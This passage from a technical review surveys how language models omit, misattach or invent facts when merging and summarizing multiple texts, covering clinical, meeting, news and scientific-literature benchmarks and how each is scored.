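If the average is −2.0 with the original source and −2.1 with the changed one, the score is −0.1, so the summary depends on the fact and probably contains it. If the average stays at −2.0, the score is 0, which suggests that the summary omits the fact. Karkehabadi and colleagues average the scores for up to three replacements so that the result depends less on any one of them.

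They tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary contained a chosen fact, and the other was identical except that it omitted the fact or made it vaguer. With four small open models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-14B, AUROC was 0.764 to 0.825. AUROC here is the chance that a summary with the omission gets a higher omission score than one without it. The best of the other methods, an entailment model that checked whether the summary stated the fact, reached 0.640. None of those other methods used a leading 2026 model as a judge, so the result does not show that the new method would beat one.

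Two controls show that the score responds to the chosen fact. When Karkehabadi and colleagues used replacements meant for other examples, AUROC fell to 0.53–0.55. Deleting the fact from the source worked about as well as replacing it, but deleting an unrelated passage gave results close to guessing.

A third control revealed the method's main weakness. Karkehabadi and colleagues replaced words in the source with synonyms, which should not affect a measure of content, but the likelihood still changed. Subtracting this effect lowered AUROC with a single replacement from 0.71–0.78 to 0.59–0.62. In one example, changing "simple" to "complex" in the source affected the complete summary more than the incomplete one, as intended, but changing it to "straightforward" affected the incomplete one more. They conclude that the score measures how much a summary depends on a passage, and that this dependence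 is partly on the wording.

This is a serious problem for judging merges, because a good merge often rewords its sources. Overlapping sources cause another problem. If two articles say that the supermarket is a Waitrose and the checker changes the name in only one, the other still supports the summary, so the summary's likelihood may barely fall. The checker would first have to find every mention of the fact, including paraphrases. Some of the 80 test pairs had this defect, although removing the 12 pairs with clear construction errors hardly changed the results.

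The score also depends on the summary's length, because the formula divides by the number of tokens. A change that affects one phrase has a tenth of the effect if the summary is ten times as long, so a cutoff chosen for short summaries would mark too many facts as missing from long ones. Each fact also needs its own changed sources, and the model has to process each one with the summary. With three replacements per fact, checking 50 facts takes 151 runs, including one with the original source.

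The method must be given the facts to check. For a union, these could be all the units in the sources. For a clinical or meeting summary, a person or another program would have to decide which facts are needed.

### How often models omit needed facts

Omissions outnumber hallucinations in most recent counts of errors in clinical summaries. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), clinicians reviewed 147 AI summaries of patients' charts and flagged 46 omissions and five hallucinations, according to figures quoted in *OmitEHR*.

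The difference was much smaller in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), where 47% of GPT-4's summaries had omissions and 42% had hallucinations. The notes were unusual in having redacted passages, and in 15 cases GPT-4 hallucinated content for them.

The largest sentence-level count is by Asgari and others (2025), as summarized by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) in *One note in three*. Fifty doctors checked 12,999 sentences of model-written notes and found that 1.47% of them contained a hallucination. Of the sentences in the transcripts, 3.45% had content that the notes left out. These percentages have different denominators, so they do not show that omissions were 2.3 times as common. Rarer errors can also be serious. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 44% of the hallucinations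 could have affected diagnosis or treatment.

Results depend heavily on what counts as an omission. Fox and colleagues audited 565 notes written by three commercial AI scribes. Models proposed possible errors, and a panel of other model reviewers tried to refute each one. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors that survived, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits by people.

Much of this difference may come from the panel's strict instructions. The panel upheld 24.6% of the proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of the proposed omissions. It often rejected an omission because it considered the missing fact unimportant or found it elsewhere in the note. When Fox and colleagues gave the same reviewer a lenient instruction instead of the strict one, it accepted 79.0% of all proposed errors, up from 9.3%.

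The results are closer when studies count the notes that contain omissions instead of counting individual errors. The audit found at least one omission in 15.4% of the notes, and in another study doctors reported accidental omissions in 18% of their own AI-drafted notes. Neither figure separates merging errors from choices about what to include.

There is less evidence about meeting summaries. The omissions in *COVERAGE-TRACE* were deliberate, so they do not show how often models leave facts out. The best figure still comes from *MSRS*, in which 35% of GPT-4o's summaries lacked several major details.

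## Errors found when systems merge two texts

In 2023, Hirsch and colleagues looked for the causes of omissions and hallucinations in merged texts. They read 60 unions, one from each of three systems for each of 20 sentence pairs, and grouped the errors. The systems are now far out of date and some groups contain only three or four errors, so the counts don't show how common each error is today. The groups are still useful because anyone who merges two texts faces the same decisions. The faulty versions of the supermarket and Weightman sentences below are invented examples, while those from other studies are real output.

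### Deciding whether two phrases match

The largest group has 17 coverage errors in which a system mishandled a difference in specificity. A union of the two Weightman sentences would have this error if it called him just "General Weightman". The system has probably recognized that both phrases refer to the same man, but then treated them as interchangeable. Copying only one phrase loses information, because each contains something the other lacks.

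In another sample, Hirsch and colleagues found an average of 17 such differences for every ten pairs. At that rate, 20 pairs would contain about 34, and three systems would handle about 102 in total. Seventeen errors would mean the systems got roughly one in six wrong. This estimate is rough because it combines two small samples, but even at that rate, many unions would have this kind of fault.

In eight cases, a system treated different facts as the same because their wording was similar. Suppose one report says that a minister met union leaders on Monday, and another says that the minister met business leaders on Monday. A system may drop the second meeting as a repetition because only the word "union" or "business" differs. Shared wording is still often a good clue to repetition, since reports of one event do repeat each other almost word for word.

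In five cases the systems made the opposite mistake and kept two paraphrases of one fact, as in the redundant fire union. Requiring more evidence before a system treats two phrases as equivalent would make it lose fewer facts but repeat more of them. Repetition is usually the better error, because a reader can skip a repeated fact but can't recover a lost one.

### Ignored openings and added facts

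In four cases, a system left out the opening of a source sentence. If one report of the fire began "Two days after it reopened, the supermarket caught fire", a union with this error would mention the fire but not the reopening. Systems may drop such phrases because they are grammatically optional, so the union reads well without them. Another possible cause is that the union has only one opening, so a system that starts from one source sentence has to fit the other's opening in elsewhere. Systems trained on summaries may also have learned to drop this kind of background, which is reasonable in a summary but an error in a union.

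In the last group of three cases, a system added outside knowledge. In one, a union about the television series *Doctor Who* included a true fact that appeared in neither source. A language model learns a lot about famous subjects during training, so it can easily continue a sentence with details that often appear with the topic.

As with "an electrical fire", a strict test counts the added fact as a hallucination whether or not it is true. Readers of a merged text will assume the fact came from the sources, and they cannot tell it from a false addition, which may arise in the same way.

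Outside knowledge can also be out of date. *Doctor Who* has changed its leading actor many times, so a model that adds the actor's name may be right for the year its training data ended but wrong for the year of the articles. If a test accepted true additions, scorers would have to research each one, and a model would score no higher for staying within its sources.

Someone using a search engine may still welcome a true statement that the sources don't contain. An evaluator can therefore record separately whether the sources support a statement and whether it is true. The *Doctor Who* fact would then be marked as unfaithful to the sources, but not as misinformation.

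### How often older systems joined sentences wrongly

Wrong attachment accounted for 13 coverage errors and 13 faithfulness errors. Earlier research gives a better idea of where such errors come from, although it used older systems and a different task, summarizing single news articles. The sentences those systems merged usually had much less in common than the pairs in a union test.

Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues compared five summarization systems on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* in *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization* (2019). To find fusions, meaning summary sentences that combine two article sentences, a program matched each summary sentence to the article sentence with the most similar wording, removed the words the two shared, and then looked for a second article sentence that shared at least two content words with what remained. By this count, 32% of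 the sentences in summaries written by people were fusions, compared with 1% to 24% for the systems.

Crowd workers then read 100 articles and rated 600 fused sentences, 500 from the systems and 100 from human-written summaries. About four workers rated each sentence. On average, they found incorrect facts in 38.3% of the systems' sentences and judged 21.6% ungrammatical.

The 38.3% is an average that counts all five systems equally, although one contributed 16 sentences and another 171. Weighted by number of sentences, the figure is about 43%. Some of these verdicts may be wrong, since agreement among the workers was fairly low and they also rejected about 12% of the sentences written by people.

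The workers also recorded how each sentence had combined its sources:

| How the sentence combined its sources | Judged faithful |
|---|---|
| Joined parts of similar length, one after the other | 82.6% |
| Joined a longer part of one sentence to a shorter part of the other | 69.4% |
| Replaced a pronoun or description with a different description from the other sentence | 53.1% |
| Any other way | 25.2% |

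Sentences made mostly by pasting the source texts together were the most reliable. The third row covers the kind of replacement needed in the union of the fire sentences, where the supermarket's name and address replace "the store". Nearly half of such replacements produced an unfaithful sentence.

The last row is harder to interpret. Workers found that the two article sentences the program picked contained the information in only 27% of these summary sentences. In many cases, the program had probably picked the wrong pair, or the system had invented the content without merging anything.

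In nine of the ten comparisons between two systems, the system with the higher ROUGE score produced fewer faithful fusions. Pointer-Generator had the lowest ROUGE score, but 76.9% of its fusions were faithful, probably because it relied most on pasting. Bottom-Up added to Pointer-Generator a separate program that chose which words to copy, which raised the ROUGE score but lowered faithfulness to 56.9%. Lebanoff and colleagues suspect that Bottom-Up joined passages that did not belong together. A system that chooses content well may still make merging harder, because two important passages may not be suitable for the same sentence.

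### The links between two sentences

To merge two sentences correctly, a writer has to know which people, things and events they share. *Understanding Points of Correspondence between Sentences for Abstractive Summarization* (Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of systems getting this wrong. In one source sentence, the actor Robert Downey Jr. walks out of an interview with a British journalist. In the other, the journalist asks about the actor's political beliefs and his past. Pointer-Generator produced "Robert Downey Jr started asking personal questions about the actor's political beliefs." In another example, an actress refused to leave when asked, but a system's summary stated that a police officer refused.

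The study divides the links between sentences into five types:

- a pronoun, such as "they" for the bodies mentioned in the other sentence
- a name, such as "Johnny Kemp" for "the singer"
- a common noun, such as "a nurse" in one sentence and "a former nurse" in the other
- a repetition of the same words
- related events, such as "died" and "drowned"

Crowd workers marked these links in 1,599 examples, each with two article sentences and a summary sentence a person wrote from them. Their agreement on which words to mark was moderate to good (kappa = 0.58). Only 38% of the links between source sentences involved a shared word, so a system that looks for shared words would miss most of them. The workers found no link in 6.5% of the examples. In one of these, the source sentences are "The two men speak" and a sentence in which Scott gets out of the car and runs away, which are connected only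 because one event follows the other.

Three programs that work out which words refer to the same person or thing did poorly on these examples, with the best finding 26% of the linked text. It did much better on repeated words (55%) than on common nouns (17%) or events (2%). The result for events is not surprising, since such programs focus on people and things, but merging texts also requires recognizing that "fired" and "dismissed" describe one event.

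In *Learning to Fuse Sentences with Transformers for Summarization*, Lebanoff, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2020) gave the links between phrases to a transformer, the kind of network that language models are built on. One version put markers around the linked phrases. Another restricted part of the attention mechanism to attending from one linked phrase to the other.

For 200 examples, five crowd workers each judged whether a fused sentence was true to its sources and added no new meaning. They accepted 70.9% of the sentences from the attention version and 71.7% of those from the same model without links. This comparison does not support Lebanoff and colleagues' conclusion that modelling the links is crucial. The version with markers drew on both source sentences more often than the model without links (56% of outputs against 51%), but people did not rate its accuracy.

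The workers accepted even fewer of the sentences written by people, 67.2%, partly because these sometimes contained information from elsewhere in the article. People also reworded more. Only 72% of the words in their sentences came from the sources, compared with about 92% for the transformers, and workers may have mistaken some of the rewording for new meaning. Reusing the sources' phrases therefore helps a merge score better with human judges as well as with ROUGE.

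One example from the same study combines several of the errors described so far. In the first source sentence, the International Criminal Court opens a preliminary examination into the situation in Palestinian territories. In the second, Israel and the United States oppose the Palestinians' efforts to join the court. Without the links, the model produced "Israel, U.S. and the United States are investigating possible war crimes", which names the United States twice and attributes the investigation to the countries instead of the court.

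With the links, it wrote that Israel and the U.S. "opposed the ICC's investigation". The study presents this as the best output, but it is also a wrong attachment, because in the source the two countries opposed the Palestinians' attempt to join. They may well have opposed the investigation too, but then, as with *Doctor Who*, the statement would be true and still unfaithful to these two sentences. A reader would probably believe this output, unlike the first, which is obviously nonsense.

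### Summarizing only what two texts share

The largest recent study of merging pairs of texts is about intersections. In 2025, Salvador and colleagues published an expanded version of their benchmark at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. It adds human evaluation and covers nearly a million summaries that language models wrote from 272 pairs of texts. Each pair has more than 3,000 summaries because the study combined many models with many prompts. This makes the collection better suited to studying the effect of prompts than to showing how models handle different kinds of text.

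The prompts range in detail from the two texts with no instruction to a prompt that lists the subtasks and explains how the output will be scored. Without an instruction, a model that includes a fact from only one text has not made a merging error, because it was not told to include only information found in both. Results for different prompts therefore have to be kept separate.

Half of the pairs are news stories, with one story in each pair from a left-leaning outlet and the other from a right-leaning one. The rest are passages from companies' privacy policies. Three people wrote references for each pair, and the news pairs have a fourth from AllSides, the website that collected the stories. For the news pairs, the three writers at first disagreed about what counted as common information, and some wrote few words or none. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two people had written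 15 words or more. This removed 13 of 150 pairs, probably including some with very little in common. A model that invents common ground would be less likely to do so on the remaining pairs.

One privacy example compares Amazon with the hat retailer Lids. Both companies encrypt customers' information with SSL software, but only the Lids passage says that the software is "Thawte Certified". All three references correctly leave that detail out. A union would have to include it, so a model that always keeps the more specific phrase would do well at writing unions but badly at extracting only the shared information.

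The three references still differ widely. One has 85 words and follows the shared passages almost word for word. Another has 33 words and leaves out the advice to protect one's password, which both policies contain. The strict definition counts this as an omission, even though a person wrote the reference. A model that correctly included the advice could therefore lose points. Untrained workers had similar trouble with intersections in 2010, so low scores on this task may partly reflect flaws in the references.

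### The missing test of current models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested models on strict unions of two texts. GPT-3's scores from 2023 don't show how current models would perform, because models have improved a lot since then. Several recent projects are similar but measure something else.

Hossain and Karmaker tested whether models recognize overlap, without having them write a merged text. They gave 4,513 pairs of texts to 14 open models, including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and OLMo 3.1, and had the models list the overlapping, conflicting and unique clauses. This could show whether a model mistakes two similar facts for one, but not whether it would attach a detail to the wrong person when writing the merged text. Letting models reason before answering often produced very long reasoning without improving the lists, so more reasoning is not an easy fix for missed overlap.

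In the memory system for AI agents in *MEMOIR* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B merges stored entries into new text, and a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, checks each result under three prompts. Under one prompt, it must search for any lost fact, name, number, date, qualifier or relation, and reject the merge if it finds one. That list would cover differences in specificity as well as wrong attachments. But the study by Zhang and colleagues showed that the smaller model is a doubtful judge. The system also discards merges that fail, so the quality of the ones it keeps would not show how often Llama 3.3 merges correctly.

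Other projects score coverage too loosely for a union. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model combines several sources about a user, and coverage is the percentage of sources reflected in the result. By that measure, "A fire has destroyed part of a Waitrose supermarket" would score 100% on the fire sentences because it contains something from each, even though it omits the address, the fire crews and the investigators. *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts* (2026) includes a task closer to a union, in which a model merges documents to keep as much information and repeat as little as possible. It measures both with ROUGE, which has trouble with rewording and misplaced details.

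### Which checks find which errors

The table shows which errors three kinds of check can find if the checker makes no mistakes. The counts are from Hirsch and colleagues, with each wrong attachment counted once.

| Error | Count | Do both sources together support the text? | Is each source fact in the text? | Does the text repeat anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less specific phrase kept | 17 | No | Yes, if the list of facts includes the detail | No |
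| Wrong attachment | 13 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two similar facts taken for one | 8 | No | Yes, if the list keeps them apart | No |
| Sentence opening ignored | 4 | No | Yes | No |
| Paraphrase repeated | 5 | No | No | Yes |
| Outside knowledge added | 3 | Yes | No | No |

A perfect support check would therefore have found only 16 of the 50 errors. This limit applies even to detailed checks. The prompt in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) distinguishes eight types of error, including wrong people or things, wrong circumstances such as time or place, and wrong links between statements, but none of the eight is an omission or a repetition.

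To catch a detail attached to the wrong person or thing, a checker has to test the whole statement. "Someone asked personal questions" is true of the interview with Downey, but the full statement is false because it misidentifies who asked them. To catch facts added from outside the source texts, a model judge has to rely only on those texts, which may be difficult if the added fact about *Doctor Who* was also in its training data.

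Two-way entailment with a correct reference can in principle find every error in the table except repetition. Another check, which needs no reference, is to swap the sources, run the model again and compare the results. Salvador and colleagues point out that the order of two texts should not affect what they have in common, and the same is true of their union. If "Francis" appears in only one of the two unions, the other has lost it. The check misses errors that appear in both orders.

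The evidence that errors persist is strongest for omission. GPT-4o left major details out of many of its meeting summaries in *MSRS*, and commercial AI scribes still leave facts out of medical notes, but those studies do not sort the omissions by the causes listed here. Loss of detail may also persist. *From Single to Multi* examined multi-document summaries by five models, including GPT-4o, and traced most errors to ignored instructions or overly generic statements. There seem to be no comparable counts of wrong attachments, repeated paraphrases or outside knowledge when current models merge two texts. Researchers could get them by running current models on the 477 test pairs from 2023 and having judges compare each union with both source sentences instead of the reference.

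## Merging many documents

The union of a hundred articles would be as long as a book, which is too much to write by hand just to test a model. To establish what the output should contain, researchers therefore either plant known facts in documents made for the test or take a checklist of facts from a survey that an expert has already written.

### Planting facts in the documents

In *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) had language models write both the facts and the documents. For a topic such as three students discussing an exam, a model listed subtopics, such as managing stress, and then specific facts for each. One fact is that a student uses the meditation app Calm for 15 minutes each morning. The model then wrote 100 documents of about 750 words, each with a random selection of the facts. An average collection has 62 facts on nine subtopics, and each fact appears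 in at least five documents. The researchers therefore knew what a summary of any subtopic should contain and which documents it should cite, without writing a reference summary.

The system being tested gets a question about one subtopic and the number of bullet points to write. Each planted fact earns 100 points if the summary covers it fully, 50 if partly and 0 if not at all. The citation score is the F1 between the documents cited for a fact and all the documents that contain it. The table shows an example from the paper.

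| Planted fact | Coverage | Documents that contain it | Documents cited | Citation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A five-minute break after every 25 minutes of study | 100 | 5 | 2, of which 1 is right | 29 |
| Calm for 15 minutes each morning | 50 | 6 | 5, of which 4 are right | 73 |
| Ten minutes of deep breathing each night | 0 | 7 | None | 0 |

The second fact scores 50 because the summary mentions Calm but not the 15 minutes each morning. Coverage averages 50. The joint score multiplies coverage by the citation score for each fact and averages the results: (100 × 0.29 + 50 × 0.73 + 0) / 3 = 21.8.

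The citation score is the better test of merging. A system can cover a fact after finding it in one document, but to cite every document that states the fact, it has to recognize the repetition. Models from 2024 scored much higher on coverage than on citations. With all 100 documents in its input, Claude 3 Opus scored 76.2 for coverage and 22.3 for citations, and GPT-4o scored 66.1 and 16.2. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on citations than the other two, scoring 70.0 for coverage and 51.0 for citations. Some of the low citation scores may come from models losing track of document numbers rather than missing the repetition.

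Two people wrote ten summaries from only the relevant documents and scored 74.5 for coverage and 73.9 for citations. When Claude 3 Opus received mostly relevant documents, it scored higher than they did for coverage (81.4) but still lower for citations (50.7). Newer models seem to have no published scores on this test.

The planted documents are simpler than real ones, since they never refer to each other. The coverage score also counts only the expected facts, so a bullet point that adds an invented fact to the right one can still get full marks.

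### When "hallucinated" means "not on the list"

*From Single to Multi*, published in 2025, used the same documents but scored summaries in both directions. The researchers grouped the documents into sets of two, three, four, five or ten, with 500 sets of each size for news and 500 for conversations. They tested five models available in 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B. In one version of the task, the models summarized what the documents said about a subtopic, and the references contained every planted fact about it, like a union limited to that subtopic. In the other, the models had to include only facts that documents shared, which is closer to an intersection. The prompt did not tell the models how many facts to report.

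A model judge checked how well each bullet point covered a planted fact, then how well the planted fact covered the bullet point, and the worse verdict counted. For example, if a bullet point says that a student uses Calm every morning on the bus, but the planted fact does not mention a bus, the first check could pass while the second would find only a partial match.

The study reports recall, the share of planted facts that the summary covers, and the false discovery rate, the share of bullet points that match no planted fact. If the documents contain six facts about the subtopic and four of a summary's eight bullet points each match a different fact, recall is 67% and the false discovery rate is 50%.

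The paper calls the second number the hallucination rate and reports that it reached 45% for news and 75% for conversations. The rate includes poor selection as well as invention, because a bullet point also counts as hallucinated if it repeats another, gives a true fact about a different subtopic, or makes a general closing remark. A rate of 75% therefore does not mean that three quarters of a summary was invented.

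The researchers read more than 700 bullet points from summaries of two documents to identify the errors. The table combines their published figures for the five models on news. The columns add up to more than 100% because a bullet point can have several errors.

| Fault | Share of errors when all facts on the subtopic counted | Share of errors when only shared facts counted |
|---|---|---|
| Adds no useful information, for example by restating the topic | 61% | 33% |
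| Ignores an instruction, for example by being off topic, repetitive or not shared | 56% | 77% |
| Misrepresents a detail | 22% | 13% |
| Contradicts the documents or lacks support in them | 3% | 1% |

About nine of the 443 errors were outright fabrications. Misrepresented details, which also count as unfaithful, were more common, but most errors were statements that did not belong in the summary. When the models had to report only facts that the documents shared, the most common error was including a fact that only one document contained.

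The table covers news, while the 75% figure comes from conversations, where the rate is less certain. The researchers counted partial matches as correct. They report that treating these matches differently changes the results by less than 5% for news but about 30% for conversations.

The method can also penalize good merging. It pairs each bullet point with one planted fact, and most of the bullet points it wrongly counted as hallucinations had merged two broad ideas into one.

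Adding documents mainly increased omissions. As sets grew from two documents to ten, recall fell, while the false discovery rate usually changed by no more than five percentage points. The researchers link the fall in recall to the number of bullet points, which did not keep up with the number of facts to report.

In a further test, the models were told to answer "No insights found" when asked about a related subtopic that the documents did not discuss. GPT-3.5 wrote a summary anyway in about 79% of the conversation cases. Llama 3.1 did best, but still wrote one in about 29% of the news cases. All the models became less likely to give the right answer as the number of documents grew. Some of these summaries may have contained true statements about other subtopics, so this test is also an imperfect measure of invention.

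### A checklist from an expert's survey

*DeepSynth-Eval*, first released in January 2026, uses real documents. It is built from published survey papers, mostly in computer science, each of which merges the findings of many other papers. A language model infers what request each survey would answer and drafts a checklist of what a good answer should contain. Six computer scientists reviewed and edited 322 of these drafts and kept 96. The model being tested receives the request, along with material from the papers in the survey's bibliography, so it does not have to search.

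Each task has about 200 checklist items. Roughly 128 cover facts, such as an important method or dataset, and the other 72 or so cover organization. Two experts can sort the same papers in different but equally sensible ways, so the prompt specifies the categories, and the organization items check whether each method is in the right one. These items can detect a kind of wrong attachment, in which the report puts a real method in the wrong category.

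A model judge gives each item 1 point if the report mentions it correctly, 0 if the report leaves it out and −1 if the report gets it wrong. The items are in groups, and each group has a threshold for full marks, because a good survey does not need every possible example. The group's score is its total divided by the threshold, up to a maximum of 100%. With ten items and a threshold of eight, this gives:

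| Correct | Missing | Wrong | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 100% |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 75% |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 75% |

A strict union test would penalize the two items missing from the second row, but here leaving them out counts as a legitimate choice.

The researchers had models write the report in two ways. In the first, the model wrote the report in one pass from summaries of the papers. In the second, it planned the report, then worked section by section, choosing papers, reading their full text, taking notes and writing the section. It then polished the whole report. Precision is the share of mentioned items that the report gets right.

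| Model | Score, one pass | Precision, one pass | Score, planning first | Precision, planning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.3 | 85.5% | 33.3 | 95.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.8 | 79.9% | 35.5 | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.4 | 79.8% | 30.4 | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3 | 69.5% | 17.3 | 90.1% |

The original surveys scored 96.1, with 99.6% precision. This confirms that the judge can find the checklist items when they are present, but it does not measure human ability, because the checklists came from those same surveys. A second expert given the same papers would choose some different facts, as people did when merging sentences in Daumé and Marcu's experiment, and would lose points for it. The study did not score a second expert's survey, so nobody knows how much of the gap between 33.3 and 96.1 reflects ordinary disagreement among experts about what to include.

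The scores also depend on more than merging, because DeepSeek-V3.2 summarized every paper before the tested model saw it. If a summary left out a dataset's name, a model writing in one pass could not include the name but was still marked down for omitting it. The models that planned first could recover such details by reading the full text of some papers, so their better scores may come partly from reading more.

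GPT-5.2 lost further points while polishing. In 37 of its 96 reports, it apparently referred to an earlier draft instead of writing the text out again. In one report, an entire section is just a note that the content is "unchanged from draft Section II." Excluding those 37 reports, its average was 37.0. The facts were in the draft, so selection and merging did not cause this loss.

### Why omissions dominate

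The scores and precision figures roughly indicate how much the reports left out. If we ignore the thresholds and group weights, GPT-5.2's score of 28.3 and precision of 85.5% imply that its one-pass reports got about 34% of the items right, got 6% wrong and left out 60%. With planning, the figures would be 35%, 2% and 63%. By this estimate, planning reduced GPT-5.2's errors but hardly increased the share of items it got right.

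For many tasks, the papers total more than a million words, so any readable report has to leave out most of what they say. Weaker models left out even more by writing broad overviews with few specifics. The scoring also favors omitting a claim over making a guess that is likely to be wrong, although the models did not necessarily have this information.

Another possible cause is that language models do not explicitly track which claims they have kept, generalized or dropped. *ReadingMachine* (2026) suggests this interpretation without testing it. The paper describes a system that reads a large collection of texts, looks for claims missing from its synthesis and adds them back. Later rewriting did not reliably preserve these additions. A lack of explicit tracking would explain why the system had to keep checking for losses.

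Models also lose detail from the facts they do include. *Gavel* (2026) scores summaries of long legal cases on 26 items, such as the filing date and the terms of a settlement. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 out of 1 on filing dates, but its median over all items was 0.43, and it scored 0.12 or less on three items about settlements. Across the models tested, summaries were more often too vague about an item than too detailed, with median rates of 76.5% and 26.5%. Unlike a filing date, which is a single value, settlement terms may consist of several details that the summary has to collect.

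Models also omit information when they receive only a handful of documents and don't have to search for them. Besides the omissions in GPT-4o's meeting summaries, *MSRS* reports that 40% of DeepSeek-V3's story summaries left out several minor details, even though the model had received the relevant chapters.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did better in the same study. A model judge scored each summary from 0 to 100 on how well it matched summaries written by people.

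| Model | Stories | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.9 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 68.2 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.7 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5 | 81.1 | 60.8 |

GPT-5 was the best model on both tasks. It shared fewer two-word phrases with the references than GPT-4o did, so it would have ranked below GPT-4o on ROUGE. The study did not count omissions in GPT-5's summaries, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from including more details.

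Irrelevant documents also lowered scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.7 on stories when given only the relevant chapters, but 61.3 when given the whole collection of 1,138 chapters. Using a search program to pick out chapters likely to be relevant raised the score to 70.6. Even a model that accepts a million tokens of input may therefore merge better if another program first removes irrelevant documents.

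### Errors passed between agents

Many research systems divide the work among several agents. One agent summarizes search results, another turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Each merged text becomes a source for the next, so an error in an early summary can end up in the report with a citation attached.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced such errors in three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. They compared each sentence only with the information that the agent had received, so they didn't blame an agent for faithfully repeating another agent's mistake.

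For each sentence that needs a citation, a judge based on GPT-5 mini makes up to three checks:

1. It collects every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If the passages together do not fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. It removes the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited information.
3. It looks at the sentence's own citations. If there are none, or if they do not cover all the necessary sources, the sentence has a citation error.

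Suppose an agent merges the two reports of the supermarket fire and cites only the first. Its sentence can be faithful and still fail the third check, because the name Waitrose comes from the second report. Merged sentences are especially prone to this error, since they need a citation for each source they use.

To test the method, two people labelled each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed with a kappa of 0.71. The method matched the final labels for 76% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.62. This agreement is good enough to detect large differences between agents but not small ones.

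The researchers ran each system on 20 research questions and checked up to ten sentences per agent for each question. The table shows the share of sentences with any of these errors.

| Agent's task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize one document | | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarize all the documents from a search | 62.0% | | |
| Write research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
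| Write a chapter | | 61.6% | |
| Assemble the report (orchestrator) | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that summarized one document made far fewer errors than the one that summarized several. This is consistent with merging being harder than summarizing, but the comparison is not controlled. Only one agent summarized several documents, and the agents use different models and prompts. An agent summarizing one document also has only one source to cite, so it has fewer chances to make citation errors. A better test would give the same agent one document and then several.

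Citation errors and hallucinations need separate counts because a true statement with an incomplete citation is hard to verify, while a hallucination may be false. In AI-Q, hallucinations made up 79% of the errors in the research notes and 31% of the orchestrator's errors. Multiplying these shares by the error rates in the table gives hallucinations in about 56% of the sentences in the notes and 10% of the orchestrator's sentences. None of the errors by MS-Agent's orchestrator were hallucinations.

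In both of those systems, the orchestrator runs on a stronger model than the agents that supply it. TrajectoryKit uses the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, for every agent, and hallucinations made up most of the errors at every stage. Its orchestrator repeatedly attached invented statistics to real sources. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that model strength explains the difference, but note that they did not test this by swapping models within one system.

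Separating the types of error also changes how the systems compare. In the final reports, the cited sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. However, hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, 11% in MS-Agent's and 95% in TrajectoryKit's. If each unsupported sentence had one error, about 13% of these sentences would be hallucinations for AI-Q, 8% for MS-Agent and 88% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent's low support rate comes mostly from poor citations, some of which pointed to another agent's notes instead of the original sources.

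The researchers also tried two ways to improve AI-Q. One replaced the research notes with excerpts from the sources, so the orchestrator no longer relied on an earlier merge. The other instructed the orchestrator not to use information without citations. Each change raised the share of properly supported sentences from about 64.5% to nearly 70% on 50 questions, without lowering the overall quality of the reports. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

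Like other support checks, this method can't detect omissions.

### Three syntheses of 102 articles

In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Two of the researchers knew the topic well, and Schultz and others had reviewed 102 articles that use the term. They considered 18 of these substantial because the plume was important to the articles' arguments. The other 84 mentioned it only in passing.

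The first obstacle was finding the articles. Of five AI tools that searched on their own, the best found 42. With a university library login, Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol) found 82 and Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5) found 79. An ordinary AI-written review may therefore omit an article because the tool could not open it.

The merging test removed this obstacle by supplying all 102 articles. Codex, Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM each wrote a synthesis on ten themes, such as where the air comes from and which hazards it causes. Two experts rated the results from 1 to 5 on five criteria without knowing which tool had written each one. Reviewer A had led the original review, while reviewer B had no part in it.

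| Tool | Words | Substantial articles cited, out of 18 | Passing mentions cited, out of 84 | Mean rating, reviewer A | Mean rating, reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7,480 | 18 | 61 | 4.32 | 2.82 |
| NotebookLM | 3,624 | 16 | 25 | 3.68 | 2.78 |
| Codex | 3,919 | 13 | 14 | 3.34 | 2.92 |

Claude Code was the only tool to cite all the substantial articles, but it did so by citing more than three quarters of the collection. Citations are also only a rough measure of coverage, since a synthesis can cite an article for a minor point and leave out its main finding.

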